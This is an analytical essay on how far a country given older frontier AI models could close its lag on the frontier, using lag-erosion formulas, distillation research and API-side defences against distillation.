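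Lambert later became more doubtful. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, he says distillation is most useful at the start of post-training, when a developer fine-tunes a model on examples. It helps particularly when a laboratory moves into a new area, such as research-level physics problems, where American models are far ahead. After that, the developer still has a long process of generating more data, filtering it and applying reinforcement learning. Distillation's share of the final performance shrinks as this later work contributes more.

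He also disagrees with CNAS about how useful a strong model is as a grader in reinforcement learning. He says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade very few samples, that graders are messy, and that the strongest models cost too much to use throughout a training run. An older model running on the recipient's own chips would cost less, but it would still take chips away from training.

In February, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was an unusually good teacher for long tasks with tools, but he expected other models to match it within months. For mathematics, he said, developers already had plenty of models to distill from. If skills generally spread this fast, the recipient could learn little from a twelve-month-old model that it couldn't learn elsewhere.

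In the later post, however, he reports that the strongest model is often a poor teacher. Teams building open reasoning datasets have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller model that they didn't expect. If so, an old model could still be a good teacher, but so could many models that anyone can download. In both cases, the recipient has alternatives to the shared model.

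### The newer models that the leader keeps

A sharer that transfers only its older models can use a much newer teacher for anything the recipient does with a year-old one. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could restrict their most powerful models to themselves or to selected customers. According to Interconnects, leading laboratories already use internal-only models to generate training data.

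The difference could matter more in research. A leader with more compute can have more copies of a better model write code and run experiments. In April, Epoch AI thought the resulting gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected them to grow within a few years. The gap in capabilities could then widen even if the gap in compute did not.

Lambert discussed how soon this might happen with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (September 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the making of better AI. The published OpenAI figure that most struck Denain was that its researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. Some of this growth might reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT. Denain thought the figure showed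 that researchers were getting a lot of value from Codex, but he didn't consider it strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration within six months. Both he and Lambert said they were very uncertain.

A faster leader would make the lag harder to reduce. Once frontier models are improving twice as fast, a given improvement to the shared model makes up for half as many months of the lag. The lag in months would not necessarily grow, though, as long as the sharer keeps to the schedule.

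The sharer may also find it hard to keep its best models to itself. Lambert argues that no leading laboratory will soon risk giving up API sales, because they are basic to its business. A government could order the laboratories to stop selling access to their newest models, but the laboratories would lose revenue that helps pay for their compute.

### Recipients with plenty of compute

The sceptical case is strongest when the recipient already has good researchers but too few chips. It is weaker for a recipient with many chips and poor methods, which would have the compute for experiments, training runs and reinforcement learning, and might get some of the knowledge it lacked from a shared model.

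Training methods can greatly affect how much compute a model needs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. It also suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. A recipient that wasted most of its compute could therefore gain as much from better methods as from many more chips. The recipient would learn some of these methods from the weights, and many more if the sharer included the training code and data.

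A government could also concentrate chips that its companies now use for other purposes. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. China has many chips it could concentrate. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that Horinger had used only 11% of its total 910C stock by August. All 907,000 would equal roughly 690,000 H100s, which is about 60% of Colossus 2 and slightly more than Epoch AI estimates SpaceX's AI division was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government may be moving toward a larger push for advanced AI.

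It is harder to concentrate the chips on one training run when they are in many places and the companies that own them have customers to serve. Epoch AI says that about half of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 are a version designed for processing users' requests rather than for training. The leaders would also keep adding compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

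American policy could increase China's supply of AI compute faster than Chinese planning could. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A recipient with those chips would probably get more value from an older model, since it could run more copies and train the model further. A sharer that wants to keep its lead therefore has to consider its chip exports and model transfers together.

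### Where the two views part

Both sides agree that a recipient can reach the shared model's level, which takes no effort if it receives the weights. They disagree about how far it can then go beyond that level, and at what cost. If a modest amount of further training can advance a year-old model by several months, the optimists about catching up are right, even if compute is scarce. If such gains require reinforcement learning on the scale of a leading developer, most recipients won't be able to afford them.

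CNAS and Lambert also disagree about how much a particular old model adds. CNAS expects a follower's gains to carry over into its next model, while Lambert sees distillation as an early step that matters less and less.

The disagreement about research assistance is about how its effect builds over time rather than how large it is. Any speed-up in the recipient's research would add up month after month, but the leader's researchers would have better AI assistants and more chips to run them on. The recipient gains on the frontier only if the older model's help outweighs that advantage.

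Finally, the two views imply different histories. If followers were limited mainly by access to leaders' models, those with good access should have closed the gap over the past few years, and should fall back when they lose it. If compute matters most, the lag should change with the supply of chips, and losing access to models should affect it much less.

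## How to calculate how much of the lag is lost

How much of a fixed lag remains depends on how far the recipient can improve an old model and how quickly it can do so compared with the frontier. The short formula below expresses this, using invented numbers because nobody has good measurements of what a recipient gains from building on an older model.

### Measuring improvements in months

Capability gains can conveniently be measured in months of frontier progress. A gain counts as four months if frontier models took four months to improve by the same amount. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a rough way to convert gains into months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One point is therefore a little under a month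 of progress. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that December, so a recipient that improved GPT-5 to the level of GPT-5.2 Pro would have gained four months of capability.

Suppose the recipient gets a model with a nominal lag of L months, works on it for t months, and gains h(t) months of capability. The frontier advances by t months in the meantime, so the recipient's lag is

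L + t − h(t).

The erosion is the largest value of h(t) − t, or zero if that is never positive, because the recipient can always use the model unmodified. An improvement reduces the lag only if it comes faster than the frontier advances.

### A gain that runs out

Most improvements to a finished model probably get harder as the work goes on. Suppose L = 12 and h(t) = 6(1 − e^(−t/2)). The recipient at first gains capability three times as fast as the frontier, then slows down, and never gains more than six months of progress in total.

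| Months of work | Capability gained (months) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| 2.2 | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 18.0 |

The lag is shortest after about 2.2 months, when the recipient's rate of improvement, 3e^(−t/2), has fallen to the frontier's rate of 1. By then the recipient has gained four months of capability and the frontier has gained 2.2, so the erosion is 1.8 months and the effective lag is 10.2 months, even though the recipient could eventually add six months of capability to the model.

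After a single transfer, the lag would return to twelve months before the sixth month and then keep growing. But a schedule of transfers would keep giving the recipient newer models to start on. If transfers came every four months and the frontier rose smoothly, the lag would vary between about 10.2 and 11.1 months. With very frequent transfers, it would stay close to 10.2.

The speed of the work matters as much as the size of the gain. If the total gain levels off at H months and T is the number of months it takes to get about 63% of the way there, the erosion is H − T − T ln(H/T) when H is greater than T, and zero otherwise. In the example, H = 6 and T = 2, so the erosion is 1.8 months. A recipient that had prepared its data and training code on earlier transfers might halve T to one month, which would raise the erosion to 3.2 months and leave an effective lag of 8.8 months. Any wait before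 the first improvement is subtracted in full from the erosion, so a three-month wait for a training run to finish would eliminate the 1.8 months in the example.

### The same work against a faster frontier

If the frontier moves twice as fast, the same technical improvement is worth half as many months, so h(t) = 3(1 − e^(−t/2)). The best time to stop is then after 0.8 months, when the recipient has gained one month. The erosion is the difference, only 0.2 months, which leaves an effective lag of 11.8 months. At three times the original pace there would be no erosion, because the recipient would match the frontier's pace only on its first day of work and would be slower from then on.

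Changes of this size do happen. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024.

The recipient in this example has lost less of its lag, but its models are much further behind in capability. Each month of lag now represents twice as much progress, so 11.8 months equals nearly 24 at the old pace.

If the frontier sped up, the erosion would shrink only after roughly a year, once the shared models themselves came from the faster period. A lag in months is the time since the frontier passed the recipient's level. Just after a speed-up, a twelve-month-old model still dates from the slower period, so improving it is worth as many months as before.

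It also assumes that the recipient works no faster than before. If the frontier sped up because of methods that developers soon published, the recipient could use them too, and h(t) might double along with the frontier's pace. The erosion would then return to at least 1.8 months.

### A lasting change of speed

Now suppose the shared model lets the recipient keep advancing at 1.2 times the frontier's pace. Then h(t) = 1.2t, and the lag falls by 0.2 months every month. A twelve-month lag would close in 60 months. The recipient needs nine months to reduce its lag by the same 1.8 months as in the case where the gain runs out, but here the lag keeps falling. A sharer that judged the arrangement by its first half-year could easily miss this later reduction.

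Reasoning models show how one advance can raise both the level of AI capabilities and the rate at which they improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best fit three of its four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A recipient given a finished reasoning model would get the higher starting point, but to get the faster rise it would also need to learn how to keep improving such models and have the compute to do so.

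A recipient that is slower than the frontier needs a research speed-up of more than 1.2 to progress at 1.2 times the frontier's pace. If it was advancing at 0.8 times the frontier's pace, making all its work 20% faster would bring it to 0.96, and it would still be falling behind. Much of a follower's progress may also come from the leader. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share d of the gap each month, so it adds less progress as the gap shrinks. If the leader advances at speed v and the follower's own research moves it at a slower speed a, the gap settles at (v − a)/d. Better diffusion makes this gap smaller but never removes it. The follower can overtake only if its own research moves it faster than the leader advances.

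Gan's follower is six months behind the leader and would take twelve months to catch up if the leader halted. In a simple version of the model, it gets about four fifths of its progress from diffusion. Speeding up its own research by 20% would reduce its lag only from 6 months to about 5.7, while improving diffusion by 20% would reduce it to about 5. If all its progress came from its own research, the same 20% research speed-up would let it gain on the leader every month until it caught up. The four-fifths share comes from Gan's assumptions, not from measurement, but it shows why a research speed-up can't be treated as the rate at which the follower catches up.

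A one-off gain could also last if the improved model helped build the next one. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), this depends on a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. An improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With a number of 0.5, for example, a four-month advantage might shrink to two months in the next cycle and one month in the one after.

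In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how close AI research is to a similar threshold, at which progress could keep accelerating without more staff or compute. In their rough calibration, each additional unit of capability, measured with the ECI, must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per unit since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists shortages of data, compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration could fade, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

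At 9%, a recipient's gains would probably fade without further help. Its own figure could well be lower, since the estimate draws on reports from AI engineers and a recipient with little compute would run into shortages sooner. If the figure passed 15%, the leader would benefit from the same feedback and start from a better model, so the recipient would gain on the leader only if its own feedback were stronger.

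### Where the recipient starts

The formula so far treats the shared model as the best one the recipient has. If the recipient's own models trail the frontier by G months, its lag after the transfer is the smaller of G and L − E, where E is the erosion it could achieve by building on the shared model. The table shows four invented recipients of a twelve-month-old model.

| Recipient | Own lag, G | Achievable erosion, E | Lag after the transfer | Reduction the schedule intends | Reduction from building on the model |
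|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong laboratories | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Good laboratories | 11 | 1.8 | 10.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weaker laboratories | 14 | 1.8 | 10.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| No laboratories | 30 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

The country three months behind gains nothing, and the country with no laboratories gains only what the sharer meant to give. How much a country can add to that depends on the country as well as the model. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) ties how fast a follower catches up to how well it can absorb new technology and to its infrastructure for innovation. In an essay of the same name, Sytsma adds that closing a gap in capabilities does not necessarily close the gap in how widely an economy uses AI, and certainly does not close the gap in infrastructure.

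Erosion is therefore most likely among recipients that are good enough to improve the shared model but don't already have a better one. A country can move in and out of this group. According to Epoch AI, China's lag on the ECI has ranged from four to fourteen months since 2023. A twelve-month-old American model would have been better than anything China had when the lag was fourteen months, but no use as a starting point when it was four.

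A recipient's own lag, G, may also depend on the arrangement. If the recipient closed its laboratories as part of the deal, G would rise by a month every month, and the recipient would come to depend on the transfers. G might also rise if the sharer cut off access to its newest models when the transfers began.

### Choosing a longer delay to allow for erosion

A sharer that wants the recipient to stay at least M months behind needs a nominal lag L of at least M + E, where E is the erosion in months. If M is 12 and E is 1.8, the sharer would set a lag of 13.8 months. If the frontier moved twice as fast, reducing E to 0.2, a lag of 12.2 months would be enough.

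The erosion may grow with the delay, because an older model leaves more room for improvement with methods that other developers have published since. It could equally shrink, because an older model is a worse research assistant. If the recipient could always recover 15% of the nominal lag, the sharer would need a nominal lag of L = 12/0.85, or about 14.1 months, to preserve a lag of twelve months. Adding 15% to twelve months would give 13.8, which is slightly too short.

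A longer delay is effective against a one-off gain, but much less so against a lasting increase in the recipient's speed. If the recipient progresses at 1.2 times the frontier's pace, as in the example, each extra month of delay postpones the catch-up by five months. Lengthening the delay later might achieve nothing, because a recipient that has moved past the shared models no longer needs new ones as a starting point. The sharer would instead have to slow the recipient, for example by limiting its use of the shared models for research. This is possible with API access but not after handing over the weights.

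It would also be hard to tell from test scores whether the delay was long enough. At the recent pace, 1.8 months of lost lag is about 2.1 ECI points. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 Pro is twice that wide, from 153.0 to 157.2. A sharer would need results from several of the recipient's models to distinguish a small loss from none, and the recipient might not submit its best model for testing. This is a good reason to start with a long delay and shorten it if the evidence is reassuring, since the sharer cannot take back weights once it has released them.

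However, a long delay makes the shared model less useful to the recipient. If the recipient's own models are thirteen months behind, a twelve-month-old model would gain it a month before it did any work on the model, and a 13.8-month-old model would gain it nothing. The recipient would have little reason to accept restrictions in return.

Finally, the sharer must decide whether to preserve a number of months or an amount of capability. If the frontier sped up to 28 ECI points a year, a gap of 14 points would equal six months of progress instead of twelve, and a sharer that cared only about capability could shorten the delay. It might notice the speed-up quite soon, since Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months in simulations. But the sharer would have to lengthen the delay again if progress slowed down, and it could not take back the models it had already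 transferred early.

### What a single number hides

The formula gives each model a single level of capability, but models are better at some skills than others. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from LM Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. They found that developers improve more in the categories where they lag, but keep their particular strengths. A recipient could therefore be six months behind in programming and fifteen in science. Applying the formula to each skill separately would show a sharer what it was risking more clearly than an average would.

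The frontier also improves more in a month at some skills than at others. In Epoch AI's comparison, the three measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. An improvement that takes the frontier two months in mathematics might take much longer on a test like this.

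The skills that matter most to a sharer may be a small part of the total. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which make AI useful in the wider economy. A recipient that improved only the narrow ones might develop its next model faster even though its average score hardly changed.

A recipient three months behind could likewise pick up a particular skill or design from a twelve-month-old model. Its lag would fall, say from 3 months to 2.8, even though the shared model was worse overall. The rule that takes the smaller of G and L − E does not include this reduction because G is fixed in it.

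If unreleased models have a constant lead over public ones, counting them lengthens the nominal and the effective lag equally, so the erosion doesn't change. But if that lead is growing, the frontier is moving faster than public scores show. The recipient's improvements are then worth fewer months than the sharer thinks, and the sharer could choose a longer delay than it needs.

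## Distillation: can a student pass an older teacher?

A recipient that has the shared model's weights can use distillation to get closer to the frontier only if the student model ends up better than its teacher. Researchers have used several methods to train students that beat their teachers, but mostly with small models and by narrow margins.

### How distillation works

A language model writes a text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match all of a larger network's probabilities instead of only the right answer. They computed the probability of option i from its logit z_i as

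q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is a temperature, normally 1. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly, so the student can learn from how the teacher ranks the unlikely options. Suppose a teacher has only three words to choose from to continue "The cat slept on the".

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Untrained student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 5 | 88% | 69% | 40% |
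| rug | 3 | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| moon | 0 | 0.6% | 6% | 30% |

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ p_i ln q_i) + w × (−ln q_c).

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and q_c is the student's probability for the correct word at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low weight w on the correct word. The factor T² keeps the two parts balanced when the temperature changes. In the example, −Σ p_i ln q_i starts at 1.01 and would fall to 0.77 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

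The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its choice of word. Training on them lowers the student's score for "moon" about five times as much as it lowers the score for "rug". Training only on the teacher's chosen word, "sofa", would lower both scores equally, although a cat could well sleep on a rug.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors. A smaller network (the student) made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned which shapes look like a 3 from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

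Most developers now train on written outputs instead. The teacher answers many questions, and the student learns to predict the teacher's text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual recipe for reasoning. The teacher writes out its steps and an answer, the developer discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest. According to the paper, training on written outputs is so common because owners of closed models often don't reveal token probabilities, and because different families of models divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up.

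A student trained this way has only continued the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. *On-policy* distillation addresses this, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. The loss for each token is ln q − ln p, where q is the student's probability for it and p is the teacher's. For the untrained student in the example, the loss would be ln(0.30/0.06), or about 1.6, if it wrote "moon", and ln(0.40/0.69), or about −0.5, if it wrote "sofa". The average loss over everything the student might write reaches its minimum of zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

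On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning, except that the student gets feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, report that the developers of Qwen3 and GLM-5 used it in post-training, and that Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the Qwen3 recipe with a fraction of the compute reinforcement learning would take.

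A recipient with the weights can use all three methods, because it can run the teacher on any text and read every token probability. An API usually returns only text. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says there is no evidence that the firms accused of distilling American models this year obtained token probabilities or full hidden reasoning.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, distilled a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters into two smaller models and averaged each model's scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The teacher scored 59.7%.

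| Student's size | Before distillation | After training on written outputs | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 8.8% | 13.5% | 23.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 15.4% | 35.1% | 42.6% |

Access to the teacher's probabilities added 7 to 10 points here, but both students still scored far below the teacher. The teacher and students came from the same family. A recipient whose own models split text into tokens differently from the teacher would find on-policy distillation harder, unless it built its students on the sharer's model.

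### How close imitation gets

The best-known results come from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned other companies' open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. These students learned only from text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, so a recipient with API access could do the same if the API showed the full reasoning. The table gives DeepSeek's scores for the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

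| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student scored below R1 on every test, but imitation improved the students a lot for little effort. When DeepSeek instead trained the 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, over 25 points below the distilled version. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

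Epoch AI used the same students to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation saves. On GPQA, the students matched ordinary models that used several times more compute. On MATH, the saving was several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI found such a large difference suspicious and warned against relying on one benchmark.

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is probably because MATH mainly tests ways of working through a problem, which a student can pick up from worked solutions, while GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on artificial tasks that varied the teacher's extra knowledge and extra skill separately. Epoch AI likewise observes that OpenAI's "mini" models,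 which it takes to be distilled, often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling many facts. A recipient could therefore close a gap in mathematics by distillation much more easily than a gap in general knowledge.

Distillation can also replace part of the first large training run. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted text. They found that a student's performance depends on its size, the amount of text it trains on and how well its teacher predicts text. The teacher's size and training data matter only insofar as they affect how well it predicts text.

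They concluded that distillation beats ordinary training only under two conditions. A teacher must already exist or have other uses that justify training it, and the student's training budget must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training does at least as well. A recipient of a shared model already has a teacher, so it meets the first condition. Recipients with less compute are more likely to meet the second, so distilling from an old model should help them most.

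Running the teacher also takes compute. In Busbridge and colleagues' accounting, training the student on a token takes about three times as much compute as running it on that token, and the teacher has to process each token once. A teacher of the student's size would therefore add a third to the training compute, and a teacher three times as large would double it. A recipient could save the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for several students.

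A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a similar result, in which small students learned more from the short reasoning of smaller teachers than from the long reasoning of larger ones. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best teacher for a 1.7-billion-parameter student was one whose reasoning was more advanced than the student's but still within its reach, rather than the strongest teacher or the easiest to imitate.

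Kajitsuka and colleagues doubt that this effect, which would seem to favour older teachers, matters much in practice. They compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one on 15 reasoning tasks where teachers far outperformed students. Distillation reliably helped on 11 of the tasks, and eight of those showed some sign that the smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher. But when one teacher was much better than the other, its students were better or about as good. This last finding rests mainly on two tasks, so it is tentative. In any case, a recipient trying to reach the frontier would be training a large student, which should have less trouble learning from a strong teacher.

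### Students that passed their teachers

A student can pass its teacher by going further in the direction in which the teacher had improved. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on competition mathematics from 15.4% to 46.0%, then used the improved model to teach the original. Ordinary on-policy distillation brought the student to 46.5%, about level with its teacher.

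Next they exaggerated the difference between the teacher and the model it had started from. If r is the starting model's probability for a token, the student's target is proportional to p × (p/r)^(λ−1). With λ = 1, the target is the teacher's probability. If the starting model is the untrained student from the three-word example, λ = 1.25 raises the target for "sofa" from 69% to 74% and lowers the target for "moon" from 6% to 4%. A student trained this way scored 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9%, so the method gained two points with little compute. But that gain is small compared with the 30 points that reinforcement learning had already added, and a λ of 1.5 made some results worse.

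Students can also combine the strengths of several teachers. Yang and colleagues trained one copy of the same model to specialize in mathematics and another in programming, then distilled both into the original. With the exaggerated targets, the student averaged 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming, compared with 46.0% and 61.2% for the specialists. Hinton and colleagues had seen a related effect in speech recognition. A single network classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, ten such networks together classified 61.1%, and one student trained on their combined predictions classified 60.8%.

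Under a schedule of transfers, the recipient would collect several of the sharer's models, but these would probably be good at much the same things, with the newest best at most of them. The recipient would gain more by combining the shared model with a model of its own that had different strengths.

A student could also pass its teacher, at least in principle, by learning only from the teacher's correct answers. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts. A developer that can check the answers could keep the successful attempts and train a student to produce such answers every time. The student would gain reliability more than new ability. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* cites findings that undistilled models can match their distilled versions if they get enough attempts.

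Selection does not guarantee improvement, however. In another experiment, Kajitsuka and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of six sizes on solutions to mathematics problems, using only solutions with correct answers. In most cases, the students did worse after training, even when the teacher had 72 billion parameters and the student far fewer. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that the models already reasoned well and that the new training may have damaged some of what they knew.

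A larger student has a better chance of passing its teacher. In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and it performed well above its teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. Presumably GPT-4 already had most of the ability, and the weak teacher's answers mainly showed it what the task was. Busbridge and colleagues later found that some students predicted text better than their teachers, and connected this to the OpenAI result.

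Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested how a student's size affects whether it can catch up with a teacher that uses scaffolding. They placed a small model inside a search program that could check its work and go back, and trained students on records of the search. Students of the same size never caught up with the model and program together, however the researchers varied the data or the length of training. Larger students matched the teacher and eventually passed it. In competition mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43.6% when a program combined 85 of its answers and partial solutions. A student of the same size, giving a single answer, levelled off near 36%, while a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

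This suggests that a recipient could take the practical route of running the old model with scaffolding that improves its performance, then training a larger model on the results. But some of the larger student's abilities would not come from the teacher. If the recipient can afford to train a base model well beyond the shared one, most of the progress comes from that training, and only the part that the old teacher speeds up counts as erosion.

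Finally, a developer can apply reinforcement learning after distillation. DeepSeek skipped this step with R1's students but expected that it would substantially improve them. It did in at least one case that Li and colleagues examined, where another team's further reinforcement learning brought the 1.5-billion-parameter student almost level with the 7-billion-parameter one. That is a large improvement, but the student is still well below R1. Some Qwen3 students did pass their teachers by a small margin, but they learned from models only slightly removed from themselves. Lambert's example of Anthropic's Sonnet passing the larger Opus is more impressive, although Anthropic had much more than Opus to work with.

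### An old teacher and a recipient close behind

A recipient whose own best model is about as good as the shared one risks losing progress by imitating it. Li and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-parameter student after its reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate its own earlier version. The student lost almost everything it had gained. The loss was nearly the same when they used R1's 7-billion-parameter student as the teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than the one it was teaching.

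The 7-billion-parameter teacher had a higher score, but it had learned from the same material by the same method as the student's earlier version. When continuing the student's own partial answers, the two teachers ranked nearly the same tokens highest. In a separate comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model with further reinforcement learning was a much better teacher for the original 1.5-billion-parameter student. Li and colleagues concluded that a teacher needs abilities the student hasn't acquired, and that the two should reason in a similar style.

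A year-old model may well fail on both counts for a recipient close behind the frontier, because its general abilities offer the recipient nothing new and a model from another developer is likely to reason differently. Li and colleagues found that a developer can reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers. But a strong recipient would then have to imitate an older model more closely to learn a little from it, and could lose skills in the process.

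The recipient would do better to use the shared model only in areas where that model is clearly ahead, such as a branch of science the recipient had neglected. The recipient could make a specialist copy of its own model for that area and then combine it with its other specialists, as Yang and colleagues did with mathematics and programming.

On-policy distillation may also be weakest on the tasks where recent frontier models have improved most. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores became less reliable the further the student got into an answer, and that instability in training began at the late tokens and spread to earlier ones. They doubt that the method in its present form suits long reasoning or multi-step tool use.

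A recipient further behind, with only API access, could build its own model that comes close to the shared model's level and keep it if the sharer later withdrew access. For a recipient that holds the weights, the gain from pure imitation, h(t) in the earlier formula, is about zero. Exaggerated targets, several teachers or careful selection might add a few points on some tests, but this would reduce the lag only if the work were quick. All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those at the frontier. The gains might be larger there, but no published result shows this.

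### What a sharer can withhold

A sharer that offers API access can choose what each answer contains: the full reasoning, a summary of it or only the final answer. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much such limits achieve in *The Distillation Game*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on outputs from three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

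On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model scored 0.8% without training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. Training on the commercial models' written reasoning raised its score to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11% after training on final answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on reasoning. Students learned more from full reasoning than from summaries, though they still learned a fair amount from summaries. Bare answers were generally the least useful.

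Hiding the reasoning therefore helps the sharer, at least against a student that hasn't yet learned to reason in writing. A strong recipient's models can already do this, so hiding the reasoning might hold them back much less than the GSM8K results suggest. Allouah and colleagues mention other researchers who trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers, which would weaken this protection further.

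Another kind of defence changes the text itself. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher away from wording that would most improve a student. Product-of-Experts, which needs less compute, blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model, so that the text reveals less of what the teacher does better. Allouah and colleagues, who proposed Product-of-Experts, tested both defences on GSM8K against an ordinary student, trained with equal weight on every example, and an adaptive one, trained with more weight on the examples that helped it most.

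| Teacher's output | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |

Both defences look strong against the ordinary student, but the adaptive student recovered most of the loss without extra queries. This modest protection would make the sharer's model less accurate and slower. Defences can also ruin the output for honest users. One team reported that rewriting the teacher's reasoning cut a student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% while slightly improving the teacher's accuracy. Allouah and colleagues examined the published data and found that the rewriting had shortened the typical explanation from 240 words to two.

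These limits don't apply to a recipient that holds the weights. The model's reasoning is hidden only because the owner's servers remove it before sending the answer, so a recipient running the model on its own servers sees every token. Antidistillation sampling and Product-of-Experts change how the servers pick each token, so the recipient can leave them out.

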